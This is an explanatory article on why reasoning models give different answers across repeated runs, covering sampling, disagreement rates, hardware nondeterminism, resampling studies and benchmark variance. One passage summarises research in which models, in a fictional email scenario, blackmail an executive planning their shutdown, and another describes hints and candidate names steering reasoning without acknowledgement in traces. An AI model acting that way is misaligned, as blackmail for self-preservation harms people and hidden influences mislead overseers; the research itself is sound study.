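# Run-to-run answer variability in reasoning models

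## What counts as a repeated run, and three readings of disagreement

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It can give different answers to the same question, even under the same settings. Researchers measure this run-to-run answer variability by asking a model one question many times and counting how often each answer appears. The counts matter to anyone who relies on a single answer. They also matter to anyone who wants to say what a model "thinks", because a split count can come from random slips, from several competing ways of solving the problem, or from the lack of a settled view.

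### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text.

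A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies the softmax, so that token i, with score z_i, gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If a model has only two tokens to choose from, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73 per cent chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 84 per cent chance at 0.6. As the temperature approaches 0, that chance approaches 100 per cent. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

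People normally run these models with sampling rather than greedy decoding. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) used the developers' recommended settings for three open models: a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off for gpt-oss-20b, and 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Each model could write up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. The model samples every token, and each sampled token changes the text from which the model computes the next set of scores. The text of the reasoning is called the trace. When it ends, the model writes its final answer from the question and the whole trace.

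Most reasoning models learn this behavior through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training stage in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer. Accepted attempts earn a reward, and training makes the token choices that led to them more likely.

### What counts as a repeated run

A run is one complete generation, including both the trace and the answer, from a fixed prompt, model and settings. A repeated run executes the same prompt, model and settings again. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark on this rule and executes each configuration 30 times. It also distinguishes reruns from self-consistency, in which a method draws several traces internally and returns the most common answer. A system that votes over ten traces produces one answer per run, so rerunning it means drawing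 ten new traces and voting again.

Rewording the question breaks the rule too. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of the same questions, and the answers to up to 23 per cent of questions changed between right and wrong. They used greedy decoding to switch off the random draw, so these changes show sensitivity to wording. A model can be consistent across reruns but not across paraphrases, or the reverse.

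*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a fixed output distribution, under one prompt and one group of settings, are independent draws with the same probabilities, like tosses of one coin. A new model version or a change in how the provider serves the model can change those probabilities, and a user of a hosted model may not know. A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical reruns either, because the serving software introduces small numerical differences. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that 1.2 to 2.3 per cent of outcomes changed in a greedy rerun of four models on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems.

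### The answer distribution and the disagreement rate

For a given question, each possible final answer has some probability of coming out at the end of a run. These probabilities make up the answer distribution. The answer with the largest share is the modal answer. The disagreement rate is the chance that two independent runs give different answers. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two runs coincide on the first answer with probability p₁², on the second with p₂², and the disagreement rate is what remains:

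$$D = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2.$$

Suppose ten runs give answer A seven times and answer B three times. If those shares are the true probabilities, two new runs both give A with probability 0.49 and both give B with probability 0.09, so they disagree with probability 1 − 0.58, or 0.42. With two possible answers, the probability of disagreement is at most 0.5, which occurs at an even split. With four, it is at most 0.75. Ecologists use the same formula for the chance that two animals picked at random belong to different species.

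With only ten runs, the formula applied to raw shares gives a result that is slightly low on average. Counting pairs of runs avoids this bias. Ten runs form 45 pairs, 21 of which join an A to a B, so the disagreement rate is 0.47. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses the pair count for this reason, restricted to wrong answers. The choice of formula matters less than the number of runs. Seven A's in ten runs are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true share for A from about 0.40 to 0.89, and so with a disagreement rate from 0.19 to 0.50. With 70 A's in 100 runs, the range for the disagreement rate narrows to between 0.34 and 0.48.

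The modal answer is also an estimate. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports 16 runs on each of 1,000 questions. All 16 runs agreed on 457 questions. On 201 questions the top two answers were within six votes of each other, and after 16 more runs the modal answer had changed on 33 of those. Two runs per question are enough to estimate an average over many questions, though they provide almost no information about any one question. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) compares pairs of fresh answers to identical prompts on 60 items, and finds that the answers differ on 8 to 38 per cent of the items, depending on the model.

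None of this is visible in a single run, since a run that ends in B doesn't show that seven runs in ten end in a different answer. The probability the model gave B when writing it may not reveal this either. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this probability in Qwen2.5-7B, drawing 64 samples on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Even the samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically gave their own letter a probability more than 700 million times that of the next best letter. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model without reasoning training, and its chains averaged about 600 tokens, so the exact figure may not carry over to reasoning models. The reason for the high probability should still apply, since by the time a model writes the letter, the preceding text already supports it.

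A one-token answer is different. If a model must reply at once with A, B, C or D, a single computation gives the probability of every option, and the whole answer distribution is there to read. With a trace in between, the probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over every trace t that the model could have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, t).$$

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the distribution in this way from any point in a trace onwards, after a fixed rule has mapped each written answer to a label, so that "0.25" and "1/4" can count as the same answer. The sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of only 1,000 tokens. The practical alternative, which the paper uses, is to estimate the distribution by generating runs and counting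 their final answers.

Two shortcuts for finding a model's modal answer fail because neither adds up the probabilities of all the traces that lead to each answer. One is to make the model answer without thinking and read off the probabilities, but *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that this direct probability differs from the sum over traces. The other is to take the answer from the single most probable trace. This can give the wrong result because many moderately probable traces that end in A can outweigh one very probable trace that ends in B. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also distinguishes the modal answer from the answer of the most probable trace.

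### Three readings of disagreement

A disagreement rate doesn't show why runs disagree. A rate of 0.42 can come from the 70–30 split or from a question on which one answer appears in 76 per cent of runs and 24 other answers appear in 1 per cent each. A spread of answers has three main possible explanations, each with a prediction that a researcher can check.

The simplest explanation is noise. The model has essentially one way of handling the question, and random sampling occasionally produces a slip, such as a dropped minus sign or a misread number. These slips do not recur, so the wrong answers should be scattered, with few runs giving the same one, and the traces behind them should have little in common. If a researcher keeps the part of the trace before the slip and regenerates the rest many times, most of the continuations should return to the most common answer. Gonzàlez I Català and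 colleagues call one such case a "stochastic miss", in which the correct answer was still the most probable one at the end of the reasoning but the run gave a wrong one. They call the reverse case, a correct answer that was not the most probable one, a "fragile success".

Noise cannot explain all of the disagreement, because wrong answers often recur. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per problem with reasoning on and again with it off, using the same weights. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Random slips would rarely produce matching answers in open-ended mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. On a four-option question, however, errors spread evenly over the three wrong letters would match a third of the time. A preference for certain letter positions can also make wrong answers recur. *When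 LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 per cent of a group of science questions for every person who ran them, but shuffling the options showed that part of this agreement came from such a preference.

Another possibility is that the runs follow distinct lines of reasoning, dividing among a few recurring methods or interpretations that each lead to a different answer. If so, the one a run takes should largely predict its answer, and continuations generated after that choice should agree much more than fresh runs do. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) give a clear example. Some responses to the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 named Arthur Meighen, who took office that July, and others named Robert Borden, who served until then. Both answers are correct,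 and the difference came from how "in 1920" was interpreted.

Answers to judgment questions can split in a similar way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, and selected eight prompts on which its answers varied. On average, 46 per cent of the answers were yes, and a question with exactly that share has a disagreement rate just under the maximum of 0.5. They then grouped the sentences from 500 traces per prompt by meaning and measured how the chance of a yes changed after each kind of sentence. The same considerations recurred, and each pushed the answer in a consistent direction. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for example, made a no more likely. This is more structure than noise would produce, but a recurring consideration is not necessarily a separate method, and one trace may contain several that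 push in opposite directions.

The remaining explanation is an unsettled belief, in whatever sense a language model has beliefs. A person who is 70 per cent sure of A might say A seven times out of ten if forced to choose each time. If a model's spread is of this kind, its stated confidence in A should also be about 70 per cent. A fact that favours B should raise B's share of the answers, and an irrelevant sentence should not change it. In another example from Nan and colleagues, ten answers to a question about the energy changes in a flashlight split five to five over whether a battery stores electrical or chemical energy. If an unsettled belief caused the split, supplying the fact should move most runs to the right option. Clarifying a question's wording is different from supplying a missing fact. Nan and colleagues clarified questions on which two older models, Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo,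 had given widely spread answers. The spread fell sharply where the researchers had attributed it to ambiguity and hardly changed where they had attributed it to missing knowledge.

Comparing the spread of answers with a model's stated uncertainty is difficult because the two can measure different things. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from uncertainty given one particular reasoning trace. The spread over fresh runs reflects the first kind, while a model that reports its confidence after reasoning is reporting something closer to the second. After reaching B in one run, a model may sincerely report 95 per cent confidence in B even though most other runs end in A. A fair test would ask for the model's confidence before it starts reasoning, or collect it from many runs.

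Existing measurements also suggest that the match is loose. Del and colleagues scored stated confidence and agreement between runs by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On mathematics with eight runs, stated confidence scored 81.4 and agreement 79.4. A simple average of the two scored 84.2 with only two runs, which would be odd if both measured the same underlying degree of belief. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

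All three explanations can apply to the same question. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two possible methods. Three quarters of runs use the first, which normally gives yes, and the rest use the second, which normally gives no. With either method, a slip reverses the answer in one run out of ten. The share of yes is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the disagreement rate is again 0.42. Two runs that use the same method disagree 18 per cent of the time, purely through slips, while two runs that use different methods disagree 82 per cent of the time. About a quarter of all disagreement comes from pairs that use the same method, and the rest from pairs that use different methods. The three-to-one split may itself reflect an unsettled belief about which method suits the question, in which case evidence about the right method should change the split but not the rate of slips.

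## How two runs of one question come apart

Two runs of the same question start from identical text, so the model computes the same token probabilities for both. The runs first differ when random sampling picks different tokens, and from then on the model is continuing two different texts. A slip, a choice of method or an uncertain belief can make the answers differ only through these differences in sampling.

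### From one token to two traces

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that at one such position "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, with a few other words sharing most of the rest. Two runs sampling from these probabilities pick different words about 56 per cent of the time. A run that continues with "I know" is likely to recall a fact next, while one that continues with "I have" is more likely to restate the given quantities. Each run then bases its next sentence on what it has already written, so the difference can grow.

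Long traces contain so many positions where two runs can choose different tokens that their wording almost always diverges. If two runs had a 98 per cent chance of choosing the same token at each step, only about 13 per cent of pairs would still be identical after 100 tokens. Even so, the runs can reach the same final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that most of the tokens a model is likely to sample change only the wording, but that a few, which they call forking tokens, change the outcome. For example, if a model asked to name the British head of state first writes "The current year is", it can answer Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 or King Charles if it is 2024.

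"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" tested whether a single token can change the final answer by generating many continuations from each position in GPT-3.5's responses and from the likely alternative tokens there. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of these shifts occurred at punctuation marks, where a reader would not expect the answer to change. However, GPT-3.5 is not a reasoning model, and its responses were short. A reasoning model has thousands more tokens in which to return to the answer it would otherwise have reached.

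### Why most differences wash out

Many alternative tokens change only the wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that look for forks wherever the model is very uncertain about the next token, because the candidates are often near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's". Generating continuations from each candidate shows whether the choice matters.

A model can also recover from real errors in its reasoning if it catches them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine reasoning models and altered them at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through. The seven kinds of alteration included a paraphrase, random characters and a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. In most conditions, most of the eight continuations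 were correct on nearly every problem. Early alterations did more damage than late ones. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", helped the models recover, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy partly because it removed them. Recovery from some alterations more than tripled the length of the trace.

These recovery rates probably don't carry over to questions on which runs disagree. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so the correct answer was probably the most common answer from the start, and a disturbed run could return to it. Models also do not always repair an error openly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after an injected error: the model silently bypasses it, corrects it in the text, or carries it through to a wrong answer. Models corrected the error in the text in 27 per cent of the altered continuations.

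A small, persistent disturbance changes answers fairly often. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers suppressed one "inert" word of the prompt while Qwen-3.5-4B solved school mathematics problems. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4 per cent of responses, and the final answer changed in 23.0 per cent. In more than half of the cases, the first word to differ was an ordinary one, not a number, a name or a logical term. The suppression lasted for the whole response, so a single different token would probably have a smaller effect.

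Wrong answers are also less stable than correct ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first three quarters of each trace and regenerated the rest. On problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b returned to its original answer 88 per cent of the time if that answer was correct and 48 per cent if it was wrong. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap remained on problems that most runs got wrong, so correct answers do not recur more often merely because they are more common.

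This partly supports the noise explanation, since a late slip may not happen again and the model may catch an earlier one on a second attempt. But a wrong answer that returns in about half of the continuations cannot be due only to a slip in the last quarter. An uncorrected slip or a mistaken method in the first three quarters had already made it more likely.

### Runs that differ without random sampling

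Rounding can make two runs diverge even when the software always takes the most probable token. Computers store numbers at limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A model's token scores depend on very long sums, and the order of addition depends partly on the hardware and on how many requests the software processes together (the batch size). If two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in their scores can reverse their order. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by almost 6 percentage points in one run, and "have" led by 0.01 in another.

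Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the variation mainly to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The paper rejects a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical results every time. The lab asked a Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode off, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and received 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab fixed the order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though generation was slower. Some serving frameworks have begun to adopt this fix, according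 to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the problem is still present in production systems.

These differences can grow larger over a long trace. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They also varied the number format. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation of its response length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. For the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. The length comparison is not quite fair,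 because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary ones only 2,048.

AIME has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The text diverged on more than 90 per cent of the 500 problems in MATH500 with BF16, and on 2.2 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Even with BF16, the reasoning model's accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware made the text diverge for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

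Individual runs changed far more than the average over many runs. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation for the same reasoning model in BF16 fell to 0.37 points across six set-ups. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish bitwise determinism, in which every run produces the same text, from distributional reproducibility, in which outcomes keep the same frequencies. They argue that bitwise determinism can hide uncertainty. A server that repeats one trace will always give the same answer, even if sampled runs would split 70–30 between two answers.

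When two tokens are nearly tied and lead to different methods, a rounding difference can determine which method a run uses. The resulting disagreement between runs is not just noise, even though the rounding difference carries no information about the question. The same is true of random sampling.

### Resampling as a measuring tool

Researchers use resampling to see which parts of a trace affect its answer. They keep a prefix of the trace, generate many continuations from it and count the final answers. Repeating this with one more sentence in the prefix shows how far that sentence shifts the answer distribution. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this distribution as the model's degree of belief, though the counts measure only how often the continuations reach each answer.

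Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply the method to sentences. A sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Here A is the final answer when sentence S_i stays in the trace, and A′ is the answer when the model writes a new sentence, T_i, in its place and continues from there. The condition keeps only those continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. To judge this, the researchers convert each sentence into a vector with a separate model and compare the vectors. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q:

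$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose 100 continuations that keep a sentence give answer A 80 times and answer B 20 times. The researchers then generate 100 continuations from just before the sentence. In 60 of them, the model writes a sentence with nearly the same meaning, and 48 of these end in A. In the other 40, it writes something different, and 16 of these (40 per cent) end in A. The sentence's importance, calculated from these 40, is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. If all 100 were counted, the share of A would be 64 per cent and the importance only 0.07, because most of the continuations restated the sentence.

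Small scores need caution because two samples of 100 from the same 50–50 distribution diverge by about 0.01 on average by chance. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the estimate is unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations replace the sentence with something different.

### Planning and backtracking sentences

*Thought Anchors* studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences. They left out everything after the commitment point, where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. A language model labelled each remaining sentence by its function.

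Sentences that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or reversed an earlier step had the highest average importance among the common types. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although calculations were the largest group, at about a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. A plan largely determines the calculations that follow it. When regenerated, a calculation usually keeps much the same meaning, while a plan more often differs in meaning from the original.

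One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12 of the reasoning, the share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model began to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share jumped. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then compared the two conflicting results, checked the arithmetic and found the error in the first count.

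Attention patterns give some independent support. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some concentrate on a few sentences in a trace. These sentences were again mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling 512 of the heads that concentrate this way reduced accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent, while disabling 512 others reduced it to 37 per cent.

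The results suggest that answers vary more because runs follow different lines of reasoning than because of noise, since the answer depended more on the model's plan than on how it carried out a typical calculation. The evidence is limited to ten problems, all chosen because the model's success on them varied. Averaging the effects of calculations can also hide serious slips, because one calculation that ruins the answer barely raises the mean when fifty others are harmless. Even if the plan matters, the plans may not fall into a small set of recurring methods, and researchers can only establish that they do by comparing whole solutions.

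### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can restate it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience to this removal. They regenerate the trace from the sentence's position and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If the match is close enough, they regenerate again from there. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

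They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model runs a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance when completely removed was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. The original measure had shown little difference between types of sentence.

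Resilience helps explain why so many differences between runs disappear, since an idea can be present in only one of two runs at some point and in both by the end. An idea that returns after repeated removal does not depend on a single chance sample, which counts against noise as the source of these plans. But because all of the traces ended in blackmail, they cannot show what distinguishes those runs from the ones that ended differently.

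The researchers also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself generated at that point changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. This is another reason to be cautious about von Recum and colleagues' high recovery rates, because their alterations were random text or written by another model. A model may recover less easily from an error that it would naturally write itself. In mathematics, however, the contrast between handwritten and generated sentences was less clear.

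### Influence that builds gradually

A hint can change an answer without any obvious turning point in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with and without a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times each way and kept 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. After each sentence of that trace, they took the text so far, added it to a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations.

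The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the prefix grew, with no jump at any one sentence. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had chosen traces that ended in that answer, so the gradual shape is more informative than the rise itself. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so the text written under its influence was enough to steer continuations toward the hinted answer. Across the full set of traces, "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

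Many small shifts in the same direction are more like what an unsettled belief would produce, with the hint acting as weak evidence. A single random slip or a single choice between two methods would not produce this pattern, since either should cause a jump. But by the later cuts, much of the shift comes from the reasoning already written, so the pattern does not show that the model held the same view before it began to write.

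### Mixed verdicts on job candidates

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study Qwen3-8B's mixed verdicts on job candidates, where there is no single correct answer. From each sentence in the 500 traces per prompt, they generated one new continuation. One continuation says little about one sentence, so they sorted the sentences for each of the eight résumés into 32 clusters and averaged within each cluster:

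$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big].$$

This separates sentences that change the verdict from sentences that only accompany it. For example, 99 per cent of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a no, but the sentence has a tiny effect because the earlier text has already led to that verdict.

Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had the most consistent effect, raising the chance of a yes on all eight résumés by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that the reminder lowers the standard the model applies. Remarks about seniority had less consistent effects than the researchers' summary implies. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of a yes by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points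 on four others. Effects of this size may be little more than sampling error, since "The candidate is John Smith", which has no bearing on suitability, had effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points.

The reminder about interviewing is some evidence for distinct lines of reasoning, because it is a different interpretation of the task. But the largest effect, 7.5 points, is far too small to divide the runs into a yes group and a no group. The verdicts seem to depend on many small considerations. This would also be consistent with an unsettled belief, except that some of the considerations are irrelevant. For example, for one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of a yes by 5.9 points.

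The candidate's name also affected which sentences appeared. When Macar and colleagues compared names typical of Black women and White men, the sentences that became more common under one type of name tended to push the verdict in the direction of the known bias (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the verdict, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This influence is almost never acknowledged in the model's traces, so a reader who compared a yes trace with a no trace would see different remarks about experience and skills, but no sign that the name had made some of them more likely.

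## How often repeated runs end in different answers

Published figures on run-to-run variation describe either how much a model's benchmark score changes between runs or how often its answer to a single question changes. The score can barely change even when many answers do, because questions that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right.

### Why a score can stay still

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i. Two runs then differ in correctness on that question with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). The average of this over all N questions is the flip rate, F. If the questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the score from one run of the test to the next is

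$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{F}{2N}}.$$

With a flip rate of 30 per cent, the standard deviation of the score across runs is 1.2 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions and 7.1 points on a test of 30, even though individual answers are equally changeable on both tests. The flip rate can understate disagreement, because two runs can give different wrong answers.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured both quantities. They asked 26 models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the academic knowledge test MMLU, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. They counted a question as answered consistently if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter. A question that only just passes still has a disagreement rate of 0.2, since 9 of its 45 pairs of answers differ. Some of their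 results on MMLU-Redux were:

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | SD between runs | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 points | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 points | 11% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 0.3 | 48.5% | 0.2 points | 74% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.3 points | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 0.1 points | 96% |
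| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 0.1 points | 87% |

At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B's score hardly changed between runs, yet it answered only about one question in nine consistently. For deepseek-llm-7b, raising the temperature lowered accuracy by 2 points and more than halved the share of consistent answers.

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, reports that small models (2 to 10 billion parameters) typically answer 50 to 85 per cent of questions consistently, and that models of 50 to 80 billion parameters are much more consistent. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers warn that the test questions are more likely to have been in the larger models' training data.

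None of these models reasoned at length. They were prompted to give the letter first and explain afterwards, and most of the experiments limited the output to three tokens. The figures therefore measure variation in nearly immediate answers, and provide little evidence of how often answers differ after long reasoning.

A steady score can also lead to too strong a conclusion. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that scores and rankings stayed stable when Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 repeated a test on project management. It infers that the models' weaknesses on particular topics are stable tendencies and not chance. That may be true, but Llama-3-8B's overall score was just as stable even though most of its answers changed between runs. Counts for each topic or question would show whether the weaknesses are stable.

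### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

Many papers on reasoning models publish only scores, but two common scores together give a lower limit on the number of questions with mixed results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports both for Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose outputs averaged more than 18,000 tokens. Each model made eight attempts at each of 120 problems from four mathematics competitions. The researchers repeated this with three seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a new seed gives new runs).

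In the first evaluation on AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B gave both right and wrong answers to at least 12 of the 30 problems. It attempted each problem eight times, was right in 105 of the 240 attempts, and solved 23 problems at least once. It can have solved at most 11 of those 23 every time, because solving 12 every time would account for 96 correct attempts, and the other 11 would bring the total to at least 107.

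The same calculation for all four competitions gives at least 37 mixed problems out of 120 for Qwen3-1.7B and at least 27 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. The true numbers are probably higher, because the calculation assumes the fewest mixed problems that fit the scores. These two reasoning models also had steady overall scores even though many of their answers changed. Over the four competitions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.0, 35.1 and 35.3 per cent with the three seeds, and OLMo averaged 63.5, 62.2 and 63.1 per cent.

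Scores on single competitions varied more. Qwen3-1.7B scored between 20.4 and 27.1 per cent on HMMT 2025, even though each score was an average of eight runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured this variation on AIME 2024 with 128 runs per problem, divided into 16 sets of eight. Average accuracy and pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight runs is correct) had standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points between sets.

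Early evaluations of reasoning models often relied on a single run of a small test. In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each. One answer moves the score by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is too high, because the true standard deviation of a score on 30 independent questions cannot exceed 9.1 points, even if every answer is a coin toss. It is more likely the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

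Even so, the variation was large enough to undermine published comparisons. Developers had reported improvements from further training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but the improved scores fell within the original model's range of chance variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs; averaging ten would reduce a standard deviation of 9.1 points to 2.9. This makes the score more reliable, but a person who asks a question once still gets an answer that might differ on another run.

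### ReasonBENCH and the risk of a wrong ranking

ReasonBENCH extends repeated testing to more kinds of task. Potamitis and colleagues compare models that answer a prompt directly with one another. They also compare reasoning strategies, which are procedures built around a model, such as voting over several traces or searching a tree of partial solutions. The comparison of models is more relevant here because all the strategies use GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model.

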